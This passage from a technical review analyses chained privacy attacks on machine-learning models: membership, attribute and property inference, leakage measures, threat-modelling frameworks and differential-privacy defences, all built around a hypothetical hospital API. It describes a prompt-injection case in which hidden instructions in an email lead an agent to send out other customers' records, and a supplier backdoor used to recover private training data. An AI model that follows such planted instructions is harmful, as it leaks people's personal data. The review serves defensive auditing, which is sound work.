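For a hospital patient with a 10% chance of membership, the entropy is 0.47 bits. A result from the loose membership attack gives about 0.025 bits on average, so the attacker would need at least 19 independent results, which repeating the same query wouldn't provide. The formula works best for something like a password that an attacker can narrow down with well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

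An attacker who chooses queries only for the information they provide can also waste them. In the example with rewards, a query about someone with a 90% chance of membership would reduce the attacker's uncertainty but not change their decision.

### Measuring leakage

Quantitative information flow treats a system as a channel, a table that gives the probability of each output for each possible secret. It then compares what an attacker can achieve before and after seeing the output. For the hospital, the secret might be whether a person is in the training data, and the output might be a flag or no flag.

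What counts as success depends on the attacker. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the analyst assign a gain *g*(*w*, *x*) to taking action *w* when the secret is *x*. The attacker might want the exact secret, a value close to it, one part of it, or the right answer within several tries. If π(*x*) is the starting probability of each secret and *C*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of output *y* when the secret is *x*, the best expected gain is

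before: *V* = max_w Σ_x π(*x*) *g*(*w*, *x*)

after: *V* = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(*x*) *C*(*x*, *y*) *g*(*w*, *x*)

Leakage is the increase from before to after. The next table applies these formulas to the loose membership threshold and to the strict one, which flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members. Gains run from 0 to 1. The blackmailer and the advertiser each gain 1 by approaching a member and 0 by approaching a non-member. Leaving someone alone earns the advertiser 0.12 and the blackmailer 1/3, because the blackmailer has more to lose from a mistake.

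| Attacker's aim | Before | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say correctly whether someone is a member | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.904 |
| Blackmail | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.336 |
| Advertising | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.124 |

The loose threshold leaks nothing to the blackmailer, because even a flagged person has only an 18% chance of being a member, but it is more useful to the advertiser than the other threshold. A leakage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the gain function used to calculate it.

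This approach assumes that the attacker knows all the probabilities and uses them perfectly. Del Grosso, Pichler and colleagues, in *Formalizing Attribute and Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, prove that no attacker can do better than one who always picks the most probable value given the model and any side information. They calculated this limit for a simple linear model, but found it impossible to estimate for deep neural networks because they have too many parameters.

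The setup assumes that side information alone doesn't change the attacker's starting odds. An earlier stage in a chain can break this assumption. For example, the property report raises a woman's chance of membership to 13.6%. The limit would still hold, because the attacker's best guess is still the most probable value.

An analyst can sometimes prove a limit on the leakage without knowing the whole channel. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, study a common training method that adds random noise. The secret is which record was used or what its hidden attribute was, and the outputs are the model's parameters after every training step. Their measure is

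Bayes security = 1 − largest possible advantage

where the largest advantage is over all starting probabilities. It always occurs when the attacker has to choose between two equally likely secrets, so the analyst only needs to check the two that are easiest to tell apart.

Cherubin and colleagues found that the method protected attributes considerably better than membership. Their bounds assume an attacker who sees the parameters at every step. They tried to find tighter bounds for an attacker who sees only the finished model, but did not succeed.

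An attack can flag people reliably even when Bayes security is high. A Bayes security of 0.98 limits the attack's advantage to 0.02, but an attack that flags only a few people can still be right about most of them.

### Adding up the leaks in a chain

Measuring each stage and adding the results can underestimate a chain's leakage. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) gives an example that fits the hospital's base rate. A secret has a 10% chance of being 0 and a 90% chance of being 1, and a noisy test reports it correctly 90% of the time. After one test, the attacker still can't do better than guessing 1, which is right 90% of the time, so by this measure the test leaks nothing. After two independent tests, the attacker can guess 0 if both report 0, and 1 otherwise. This is right 97.2% of the time, so the two tests leak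 information together even though neither does alone.

For channels that are independent once the secret is fixed, Kawamoto and colleagues prove an upper limit on the combined leakage. In the case of a single guess, with leakage measured in bits as the logarithm of the ratio of success rates, it is

combined leakage ≤ leakage₁ + leakage₂ + log₂(π_max / π_min)

where π_max and π_min are the largest and smallest starting probabilities. If all secrets are equally likely, the last term is zero and the leaks at most add up. In the example it is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, which makes the limit useless because even a perfect attack would leak only 0.15 bits. Membership inference often has uneven starting odds like these, so the limit is least helpful where the hospital needs it.

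The limit can fail if the outputs depend on each other. In another of their examples, one output is a random bit and the other indicates whether the secret bit matches it. Neither output reveals anything alone, but together they reveal the secret. The comparison of model versions by Jagielski and colleagues is partly similar. The old model's score can't show whose data the update added, but it helps the attacker interpret the new model's score. Correlation between stages can therefore increase what an attacker learns as well as reduce it.

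Analysing the full chain takes a lot of computation because the table of outputs grows exponentially with the number of components. Kawamoto and colleagues consider this analysis infeasible for large systems, even when the analyst can calculate the leakage of each component.

### What further analysis can't add

Processing a system's output can't increase the information it contains about the secret, a result known as the data-processing inequality. Once the hospital attacker has collected a set of answers, later stages can't extract more information about the training data than those answers and the attacker's other data contain. The attacker can still gain by analysing the answers better, making new queries or finding more outside data.

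The table applies this to chains from earlier sections.

| Chain | New information about the training data | Other source of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a model, then run a white-box attack on the copy | None after the copying queries | The copy may make the answers easier to analyse |
| Estimate a property from saved answers, then use it for membership inference | None | Uses information that the membership attack had ignored |
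| Compare an old model version with a new one | The old version's answers | A baseline for each record |
| Query several models trained on the same people | The other models' answers | None needed |
| Du and colleagues' cascading attack | None after the first answers | Scores people together and trains more shadow models |

A copy is made from the original model's answers, so a white-box attack on the copy can't beat the best possible attack on those answers if the attacker has the same outside data. Real attacks are rarely the best possible, which is why chaining attacks can improve accuracy a lot without adding any information. An attacker who holds the original model's parameters already has all the information that can be extracted from it, so later stages can only make better use of that information.

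The inequality also limits defences that only process a model's answers, such as rounding them. This processing can't increase the information in each answer, but it doesn't affect answers that an attacker saved earlier. Differential privacy has a similar property, which a later section covers.

### Averages and single results

The data-processing inequality holds on average over all of a system's possible outputs. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) notes that quantitative information flow measures a mechanism rather than the output someone observed, and that its proponents have questioned whether such averages are adequate.

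The leakage from a single result is hard to measure because an attacker can learn something and still become less certain. For example, if a flag raises a patient's chance of membership from 10% to 18%, the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) discusses a similar example in which the usual formula gives a leakage of −0.33 bits, although the attacker has learned part of the secret for certain.

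Extra processing that adds noise makes an attacker's guesses worse on average, but it can help the attacker in a particular case. Suppose a program reports whether a database contains a case of some disease, but gives the wrong answer a third of the time. A second program adds protection by changing half of the "yes" answers to "no". If the truth is "no", the first program may output "yes" and the second may change it to "no". An attacker who sees the first answer would then guess wrong, while one who sees only the final answer would guess right.

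Soares and colleagues respond by separating the attacker's belief, which determines the guess, from the best available estimate of the truth, which is used to judge it. A hospital auditor could do the same. An attacker who trusts a wrong property report may assign a woman a 28% chance when her real chance is 8%, and a measure based only on the attacker's belief would exaggerate what the attacker knows.

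### Choosing a model and estimating its numbers

The three models are useful for different questions, and an analyst can combine them.

| | Bayesian network | POMDP | Quantitative information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Probability of each conclusion | Best next action for each belief | Leakage to an ideal attacker |
| Adaptive queries | Only if the analyst adds each choice | Built in | Only if the channel covers a whole strategy |
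| Correlated errors | Handled if the analyst includes their causes | Handled through the hidden state | Handled by the full channel, but not by adding up stages |
| What the analyst must estimate | Base rates and joint error rates | The same, plus rewards and costs | The channel, base rates and a gain function |
| Scale | Easy for one person, hard for a whole list | Hardest | Easy for one stage, hard for a whole chain |

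For the hospital chain, a small Bayesian network is probably the best starting point because the attacker queries everyone anyway. A POMDP becomes worthwhile if the API has a tight query limit. Quantitative information flow is better for checking whether an attack not yet invented could do much more damage, if the analyst can find a bound that isn't too loose.

An auditor can estimate most of the numbers by running the whole chain on shadow models with known training data:

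1. Train models on sets with each possible mix of patients, and count how often the property attack reports each mix correctly.
2. Run every membership attack on the same people, and keep each person's results together so that overlaps are visible.
3. Run the attribute attack on the people flagged in the previous step, and measure its accuracy separately for members and non-members.
4. Repeat with other models, because error rates vary from one to another.

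*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* describes audits that report an attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a positive result, which is part of the information needed to carry uncertainty from one stage to the next. But auditing each attack separately can't show whether two attacks make the same mistakes.

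Errors in some of these estimates affect the result much more than errors in others. If the property attack is right on 80 of 100 shadow models, its true accuracy is probably between 71% and 87%. After it reports 80% women, a woman's chance of membership is then between 12.5% and 14.4%, close to the original 13.6%. At the strict membership threshold, nine false positives among 9,000 non-members give an estimated false positive rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.19%. Even if the 5% true positive rate is exact, a flag could raise a 10% chance of membership to anything from about 75% to 92%.

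An auditor can give this range instead of a single figure. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* represents unreliable evidence with credal networks, which carry sets of probabilities through the calculation instead of single values. Testing more non-members would narrow the range for one model, but the flags could still be more or less accurate on the deployed model than on the shadow models.

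## Building a threat model for a deployed system

To calculate what a chain reveals, an analyst needs to know which attacks to include, who could run them, and how often each one is wrong. Published frameworks help with the first two, but none of those described here carries an error rate from one attack to the next, so the analyst has to add that calculation.

### LINDDUN and its extension to generative AI

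LINDDUN, developed at the Belgian university KU Leuven, is a method for finding privacy problems in the design of a software system. Its name stands for seven types of threat:

- **Linking:** connecting pieces of data to learn more about a person or group.
- **Identifying:** learning who someone is.
- **Non-repudiation:** being able to pin a statement or action on someone.
- **Detecting:** working out from observation that someone is involved.
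- **Data disclosure:** collecting, storing or sharing too much personal data.
- **Unawareness and unintervenability:** failing to inform people or give them control.
- **Non-compliance:** breaking laws, standards or good practice.

The analyst draws a data-flow diagram, in which arrows show how data move between users, programs and databases, and checks each arrow for the seven types of threat. Each type has a threat tree that divides it into more specific causes. These trees look like attack trees, but their branches represent kinds of cause rather than steps in an attack, so they can't show that one threat leads to another.

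In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) extended LINDDUN to systems that generate text or images. They reviewed about 60 papers and grouped the attacks by who gains access to what. Three researchers also applied ordinary LINDDUN to a chatbot that answers employees' questions about topics such as holiday allowance, and found 127 threats. Based on this work, they added nine causes to LINDDUN's threat trees. One is "fabrication", where someone treats personal data invented by a model as true.

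To test the extension, a team applied it to an AI agent that books travel and writes messages for its user. They found 98 threats, nine of them from the new causes, and didn't need to add any more causes. Liao and colleagues conclude that building on an existing framework was right. But the test can't show how many threats the team missed, since there was no independent list to compare with.

Membership inference comes under Detecting in this scheme. The framework records even a multi-step attack as a single threat. In one example, a supplier plants a backdoor in a model, a customer trains the model further on private data, and the supplier then uses the backdoor to recover those data. An analyst who sees only one entry may not notice that the customer could stop the attack at several points. Bellemans, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Right Tool for the Job* that the extension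 also leaves the choice of controls to the analyst.

*PTMF* (Alalade and Matrawy, 2025) models the order of steps in an attack. It arranges LINDDUN's causes under tactics from the ATT&CK catalogue, in five phases that run from the attacker to the result. Alalade and Matrawy designed it for networks of smart devices and used a questionnaire to ask experts which paths attackers take. The phases describe an intrusion, so they don't suit an attacker who only sends queries.

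### PriMod4AI

Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PriMod4AI*, argue that LINDDUN doesn't cover attacks on trained models, such as membership inference. Liao and colleagues did find a category for that attack, but an analyst looking at an arrow labelled "prediction" could easily overlook it. PriMod4AI uses a language model to make this less likely:

1. The analyst describes each arrow in the data-flow diagram in a short record, with its source, destination, type of data and sensitivity.
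2. The software searches LINDDUN's trees and a catalogue of AI attacks for the seven passages most similar to that record. The catalogue comes from about 30 publications.
3. A language model reads the record and the passages, and lists the threats that apply, with reasons.

Savaliya and colleagues tested PriMod4AI on a face-recognition login and a self-driving car, using two language models. They compared the results with those of PILLAR, an earlier tool that also applies LINDDUN with a language model. PriMod4AI found between 78% and 85% of the threat types that PILLAR had found for each arrow. The two tools therefore give similar answers, though both could still be wrong.

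For the full set of threats, including AI attacks, Savaliya and colleagues measured only agreement between the two language models, which was 78% of threats for the login and 72% for the car. They reported values of 0.75 and 0.69 for Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. These values look too high because two judges who agree on 78% of yes-or-no questions can't have a kappa above 0.58, although an average of separate kappas for each arrow could be higher.

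The comparison also merges threats whose names share enough words, which inflates agreement. Under the stated rule, "model inversion attack" and "model extraction attack" would count as the same threat. For the car, one language model listed 11 kinds of AI attack and the other listed 7. PriMod4AI is therefore better used as a source of suggestions than as a complete list. It also handles one arrow at a time, so it can't find a chain that spans several.

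### The NIST and MITRE catalogues

Analysts can also start from a catalogue of known attacks, such as ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) reported in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, that ATLAS lacked attribute and property inference. The July 2026 version (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026) still has no separate entry for either among its attacks through a model's API, but it mentions both under other names. The table compares this version with NIST's taxonomy.

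| Attack | NIST, 2025 | ATLAS, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Own entry | Own entry |
| Attribute inference | Part of data reconstruction | The entry on model inversion mentions recovering "sensitive features" |
| Property inference | Own entry | The entry on membership mentions "global characteristics of the data" |
| Model extraction | Own entry | Own entry |

ATLAS also rates the evidence for each attack. It rates membership inference and model inversion as "Feasible", which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as having worked in research. Model extraction has the higher rating "Realized", which is for techniques seen in real incidents. A low rating is weak evidence of safety here, because the victims of a membership inference attack may never find out that it happened.

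Both catalogues mention links between attacks. NIST describes membership inference as a building block for extracting training data, and the ATLAS entry on membership inference links to training a substitute model. These links help an analyst think of chains but don't indicate how much one attack helps another. The ATLAS entry "Verify Attack" describes an attacker checking that an attack works before using it. This suits someone trying to fool a classifier, but the hospital attacker cannot check a list of suspected members this way.

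### Connecting harms to a system's design

An analyst with a catalogue of attacks still has to decide which ones matter for a particular system. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for AI agents. The analyst lists what needs protecting and asks the owner how bad it would be to lose each item's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each serious harm becomes the root of an attack tree. Under it, the analyst sets out the attacker's objectives, the techniques for achieving them, and the places in the system where each technique could work.

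Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate it on OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, browse the web and send messages. In their example, a developer uses it to answer customers' emails. A malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions that make the agent look up other customers' records and send them out. They give this attack the highest risk score, 9. Cutting the agent's command-line tools off from the network leaves the score at 9, because the agent can still leak the records by email or in the address of an image that a chat program loads automatically. Limiting who the agent can email and removing such image addresses lower the score to 3.

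Working back from harms to places in the system would also suit the hospital, but the method's scoring wouldn't. Each step is rated low, moderate or high likelihood, and the whole attack gets the rating of its least likely required step. Like others, the method's attack trees can't represent how a property estimate makes a membership attack more reliable. Van hamme and colleagues leave the combination of uncertain steps to future work and say that their method doesn't cover privacy threats.

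### How often attackers have the access they need

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Of these, 37.3% said outsiders could query their model and see its outputs, which is the access membership inference needs. Only 4.8% gave outsiders access to the model's parameters, which Grosse and colleagues treat as a requirement for property inference (they call it "attribute inference"). However, some property inference attacks, including the one in the running example, need only queries.

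The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

The hospital attacker needs 20,000 queries, two for each person in the billing file. Between 17% and 24% of respondents would allow that many, depending on the exact limits in the middle range. But an attacker who targets only 50 people needs just 100 queries.

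These figures may understate the risk to a hospital that sells access to its model. The survey grouped clients with employees and counted only other people as outsiders, so the hospital's customers would not appear in the 37.3%. Grosse and colleagues also dropped a planned question about whether models return confidence values, because it didn't suit every kind of AI system in the survey. The answers date from mid-2023, and most respondents worked for companies in Europe or North America. An organisation can get better information by checking its own API settings.

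### A procedure for modelling chains

The following steps combine the useful parts of these frameworks with the error rates that chains require:

1. List the secrets and the harm that would follow if someone learned or wrongly guessed each one.
2. List everything the system reveals and who can see it.
3. List the auxiliary data that each possible attacker holds or could get.
4. Describe each attack by its inputs, output and error rates.
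5. Connect the attacks, including any that use the same data.
6. Compare each attack with what the attacker could do without the model.
7. Test the whole chain as well as its stages.
8. Record the assumptions and what would change if they were wrong.

### The hospital API

The hospital group's secrets include who has the illness, who has a history of alcohol dependence, and which districts the training patients come from. A patient could lose an insurance policy if their illness or history of alcohol dependence were disclosed. Someone whom the attacker wrongly flags as having either could also lose a policy, so the list of harms should include false accusations.

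The list of outputs should include the API's confidence values. It should also include the documentation if it states that all the training patients had the same illness, because without that fact the attacker might identify members correctly and still not learn their diagnosis. Answers that customers saved from earlier versions of the model also belong on the list.

The chain needs both API access and the billing file, and few people have both. The table gives some invented examples.

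| Possible attacker | API access | Billing file | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | No | No | Nothing without first getting access |
| Clerk at a customer hospital | Yes | No | Test people whose details they know |
| Billing contractor | No | Yes | Run the chain with a borrowed account |
| Insurer that owns a customer hospital | Yes | Yes | Run the whole chain |

The insurer is the attacker to plan for, because it has a motive and doesn't need to break in. The stages described below use the error rates assumed in earlier sections, with the strict threshold for membership inference.

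| Stage | Inputs | Output | Error rates | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property inference | API answers, shadow models | Probability that the training data are 80% or 20% women | Right 80% of the time | 50% for each |
| Membership inference | API answers, billing file, property result | Probability of membership for each person | Flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members | 10% for everyone |
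| Attribute inference | API answers, length of stay, membership result | Guess about alcohol | Right for 90% of members and 70% of non-members | Imputation, right for 70% of both |

All three stages use answers from the same API, so the analyst should measure their error rates together, on the same shadow models and the same people.

Testing the stages separately can miss most of the danger. Suppose the insurer wants a list of people who have both the illness and a history of alcohol dependence. In this example, nobody outside the training data has the illness, and 30% of the training patients and 5% of everyone else have such a history. Each method of guessing is equally accurate for "yes" and "no". The table leaves out the property stage and counts the people for whom the attacker's final guess is "yes".

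| Method | People named | Share who have both |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation for everyone, no model | 3,300 | 6% |
| Membership attack, then imputation | 24 | 44% |
| Membership attack, then attribute attack | 20 | 68% |

In the experiments described earlier, black-box attribute attacks on classifiers often added little or nothing to imputation. The same result here would not show that the alcohol field is safe, because the insurer could skip the attribute attack and still get a list that is 44% right, compared with 6% without the model. Most of the improvement comes from the membership stage, which rules out nearly everyone who doesn't have the illness.

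The tester should also feed the chain a wrong property estimate and see how many names change. If the list stays much the same, the attacker doesn't depend on that stage, and hiding the share of women in the training data would achieve little.

The most important assumption to record is probably that one in ten people on the list is a training patient. If only one in a hundred were, the share of correct names in the last row would fall from 68% to 28%. The attribute attack's 90% accuracy is also a guess and needs testing. The hospital group should repeat the analysis when it updates the model, adds an output or takes on a customer who holds new data about its patients.

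### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a reason to argue that their models are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set out a test in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, or obtain such data through queries. The test covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time, technology and any other information they could get.

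The opinion also covers probabilistic extraction, so an attacker doesn't have to be certain of what they extract. It suggests testing against membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction, among other attacks, and cautions that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested.

The opinion lists these attacks individually, but its standard covers any means reasonably likely to be used. A chain built from an insurer's own records, a paid API account and some cheap shadow models would seem to qualify. If so, showing that each attack fails alone is not enough to show that the hospital model is anonymous. It is less clear how an authority would judge a list of 20 people that is 68% right, because the opinion gives no figure for an insignificant chance. The list contains health data that an insurer could act on, although someone who thinks only certain identification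 matters would call the risk small.

The answer may also depend on who holds the model. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board that whether data with names replaced by codes are personal data for a given party depends on whether that party can realistically identify the people. By the same reasoning, the hospital model might be anonymous to a customer with no patient list but not to the insurer. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The hospital group's record of who holds which auxiliary data would then be legal evidence as well as part of its threat model.

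## What defences do to a chain

Most defences against inference make an attack's results less reliable without stopping it, whereas a software patch can close an intruder's route completely by disabling the exploit. The hospital attacker still gets a score for everyone in the billing file, but the scores of members and non-members overlap more. How much this helps depends on what the attacker does next, since a list of likely members that is too unreliable for blackmail may still be useful for advertising.

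### The limit that differential privacy sets

Training with differential privacy gives a proven limit on what an attacker can learn about one training record. Consider two training sets that differ only in whether they contain a particular person's record or someone else's. Applying the definition to the event that an attack flags the person, and then to the event that it doesn't, gives two inequalities:

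TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

Adding them and rearranging gives the bound that Humphries and colleagues proved:

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

The table gives its value for δ = 0. The last two columns show how high any result from the model could raise the probability that a person is a member, given the probability beforehand.

| ε | Largest advantage | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
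|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 11% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 45% | 88% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 69% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 99.96% | 99.995% |

For a chain, the first inequality is more useful than the advantage bound. The strict membership attack in the running example flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members. Its advantage is only 0.049, which the advantage bound allows even at ε = 0.1. But it flags members at 50 times the rate of non-members, which the first inequality rules out unless ε is at least about 3.9.

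The differential privacy limit covers any chain of queries to one trained model, even if the attacker holds the model's parameters. Suppose the attacker makes thousands of queries, builds a copy of the model, runs several attacks on the copy and then decides whether someone is a member. Let *Y* be the set of models for which this procedure ends in "member". The definition of differential privacy holds for every set of models, including *Y*, so the whole chain satisfies the same two inequalities as a single attack. If the chain involves random choices, the inequalities hold for each set of choices and therefore for their average. This argument fails if the attacker has another source of information about the training set, such as a second model.

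Salem and colleagues show that the same limit applies to attribute advantage, because an attribute attack can be used as a membership attack. They also derive a limit on reconstruction by an attacker who knows every training record except one. At ε = 1, this attacker can recover the missing record at most about 73% of the time, if the possible records are all very different. Applying the definition directly often gives a much lower limit. If the best blind guess is right once in 1,000 tries, a guess made with the model can be right at most 2.7 times in 1,000.

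### Several models trained on the same records

Each additional model trained on the same people's data weakens their privacy guarantee. If a developer trains two models with independent noise, the probability of getting a particular pair is the product of their probabilities. Swapping one record can multiply each probability by up to e^ε, and therefore the product by up to e^(2ε). Under this rule, called basic composition, two models at ε = 1 together give ε = 2, which raises the limit on advantage from 0.46 to 0.76. With five such models, the limit is 0.99.

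Each time a model is retrained on the same data, the privacy loss grows. If the hospital group retrains its model every month on the same patients at ε = 0.5, the total after a year is ε = 6 and the limit on advantage is 0.995. This total comes from basic composition, which assumes the worst case, and more careful accounting gives smaller totals when there are many releases. But someone has to keep a total for each patient across all the teams that use the data. If any team trains a model on those patients without differential privacy, there is no longer a limit.

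### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of women or the patients' home districts. In a chain, those facts change the odds from which a membership attack starts. In the example of the district that supplied half the training patients, each person on the list who lives there starts with a 50% chance of membership. At ε = 1, a membership attack can then raise that chance to 73%, compared with 23% for someone who started at 10%.

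The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. A patient with five admissions may have five records in the training data, in which case the limit on an attacker looking for any trace of that patient is based on 5ε. Humphries and colleagues give an extreme case in which all *n* training records are identical, so the only available limit is based on *n*ε, which is useless for a large dataset.

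Imputation is outside the guarantee as well, because it relies on general patterns and not on any one person's record.

### Tests of combined attacks at large ε

Liu and colleagues tested their CoAT combinations on ResNet18 models trained with differential privacy at ε = 10, 20 and 50. In one test on CIFAR10, a black-box membership attack was right 52.9% of the time, and adding adversarial examples raised its accuracy to 65.9%. They conclude that differential privacy "can still be bypassed" by combining attacks.

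The combined attack's result does not contradict the differential privacy guarantee. The unassisted attack's accuracy of 52.9% corresponds to an advantage of 0.06, and the combined attack's 65.9% corresponds to 0.32, while the guarantee at ε = 10 allows up to 0.9999. An advantage of 0.32 would contradict the guarantee only if ε were below about 0.66. Jebreel and colleagues call differential privacy a rigorous defence "if meaningfully applied", but ε = 10 or more gives almost no guarantee.

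No attack can exceed a valid bound, so a measured advantage above the bound points to a problem with the test or its assumptions. Humphries and colleagues saw a small excess on their data from heart patients, even after shuffling the hospitals together. They suggest this happened because their proof allows duplicate records and the real data had none. Another possible cause is that the attack used the members' true losses to choose its threshold, which can inflate results on a few hundred records.

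Differential privacy reduced leakage in the CoAT tests, even though it guaranteed almost no privacy. The combined attack scored 65.9% with differential privacy and 85.1% on the same kind of model without it. The difference is clearer for LiRA. The next table shows the percentage of members that LiRA found at a false positive rate of 0.1%, without and with adversarial examples.

| Training | CelebA | CIFAR10 | Places |
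|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 7.8 → 28.3 | 12.0 → 14.4 | 1.3 → 8.8 |
| ε = 20 | 0.2 → 0.6 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.4 → 0.5 |
| ε = 10 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.0 |

On CIFAR10, the defence cut accuracy on new images from 67.7% to 32.7% at ε = 10, and to only 45.6% at ε = 50. A model that has learned so little has less to leak, so some of the protection probably comes from the loss of accuracy itself.

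The rise from 52.9% to 65.9% also needs checking. Liu and colleagues don't state which ε they used, and the true positive rates they quote with these figures don't match any of the three CIFAR10 settings in their detailed results. The CIFAR10 models were less accurate on their training images than on new ones, so they showed no ordinary overfitting. The combined attack may have detected some other difference between the two sets of images.

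Attribute inference supported by property inference still worked under differential privacy. At ε = 10, its accuracy was 0.769 on CelebA, 0.743 on CIFAR10 and 0.829 on Places, compared with 0.772, 0.894 and 0.895 without the defence. The unassisted attack scored 0.500 on all three datasets, probably because it gave every image the same answer, so the gain over it means little. The small loss on CelebA is more informative. The attacker recognises arched eyebrows in a complete photo, which works whether or not the photo was in the training data.

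Adding adversarial examples to property inference had mixed results. Each cell of the next table gives the attack's accuracy without and with the adversarial examples.

| Training | CelebA | CIFAR10 | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.75 → 0.83 |
| ε = 50 | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| ε = 20 | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.54 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
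| ε = 10 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.89 → 0.61 | 0.83 → 0.67 |

On CIFAR10 and Places, the support attack made the primary attack worse at every ε. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the outputs of these poorly trained models. But an attacker could detect the drop by testing on shadow models trained with the same noise, and then omit the adversarial examples. On all three datasets, property inference on its own was at least as accurate at ε = 10 as without differential privacy.

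### Coarser and noisier answers

An API can return only a label, or round its confidence values. This affects every stage that uses the API's answers and does not reduce accuracy for users who need only the label. But in the LORIS study, the attack still worked well with only yes-or-no predictions.

Attackers can recover some of the missing detail with extra queries. *AdaMixup* (2025) describes an attack that slightly alters a record *N* times and counts how often the model still returns the correct label. Predicted labels tend to be more stable around training records, so a high count suggests membership.

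Hiding a model's confidence can still leave its training records exposed to attacks that use only labels. The defence HAMP trains the model to be less confident, then replaces all its confidence values with low ones while keeping the predicted label (*Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, 2025). *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reproduces a label-only attack on HAMP by Aerni and colleagues, which identified 28.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Those members were deliberately mislabelled records, so ordinary patients would be harder to find.

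Adding noise to the answers is another option. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) adds random noise to the scores from which a classifier calculates its confidence. Moderate noise lowered the AUC of a membership attack by two to five percentage points and the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. A reduction this small in AUC would stop only an attack that was already close to chance. The amount of noise needed varied between models.

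Adding noise to an API's answers can make repeated queries useful to an attacker. If the API adds fresh noise to every answer, an attacker who averages 100 answers to the same query removes about 90% of it. The operator can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the answer for a given record, although the attacker may then query slightly different versions of that record.

### Query limits

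A query limit reduces how many people an attacker can test but doesn't make the results less reliable. It also makes the property stage more valuable, because the attacker has to choose whom to test.

Suppose the hospital group limits an account to 2,000 queries, enough to test 1,000 people with both values of the alcohol field. If the attacker chooses people at random, about 100 will be members, and the strict attack will flag five of those. If the attacker knows that half the training patients come from one district, which has 1,000 people on the list, and tests everyone there, about 500 will be members and the attack will flag 25. Without a limit, it would flag 50, so for this attacker the limit removes 90% of the queries but only half of the correct flags. The attacker would first have to learn about the district, perhaps from answers that another customer has saved.

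Query limits work well with label-only answers. If an attacker needs 50 altered copies of each record to replace the confidence value, testing the whole list takes a million queries instead of 20,000. But some attacks need very few queries. *BudgetLeak* (2025) infers whether a document is in the collection that a language model looks up before answering, and reached an AUC of 0.974 with two queries. No practical limit would prevent someone from checking a few people that way.

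### Hiding the make-up of the training data

Defences against property inference are less developed. According to *QuanText* (2026), most of them are for classifiers and change how the model is trained, such as by making it "unlearn" a property. *QuanText* proposes protecting text data before release, without training a model.

A developer can also remove records until the training data match a public statistic. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) suggests this for language models and notes that it leaves less data to learn from. If 600 of the hospital's 1,000 training patients are women, the hospital would have to drop 200 of them to reach an even split. To reduce the district with half the patients to a tenth of the data, it would have to drop 444. A model trained on the remaining 556 would probably overfit more, which makes membership inference easier.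 Leaving the home district out of the model's inputs might be better, if the predictions remain good enough.

The same paper tries changing a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, so that generated text no longer reflects the mix in the training data. This defence may fail if the attacker knows the default temperature or has the model's parameters. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) considers two attacks that a defence has to withstand. In one, the attacker generates text and counts how often the property appears. In the other, the attacker uses shadow models to learn how outputs change with the training mix. An attacker who knows the defence could apply it to the shadow models too.

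### Certified robustness as a privacy defence

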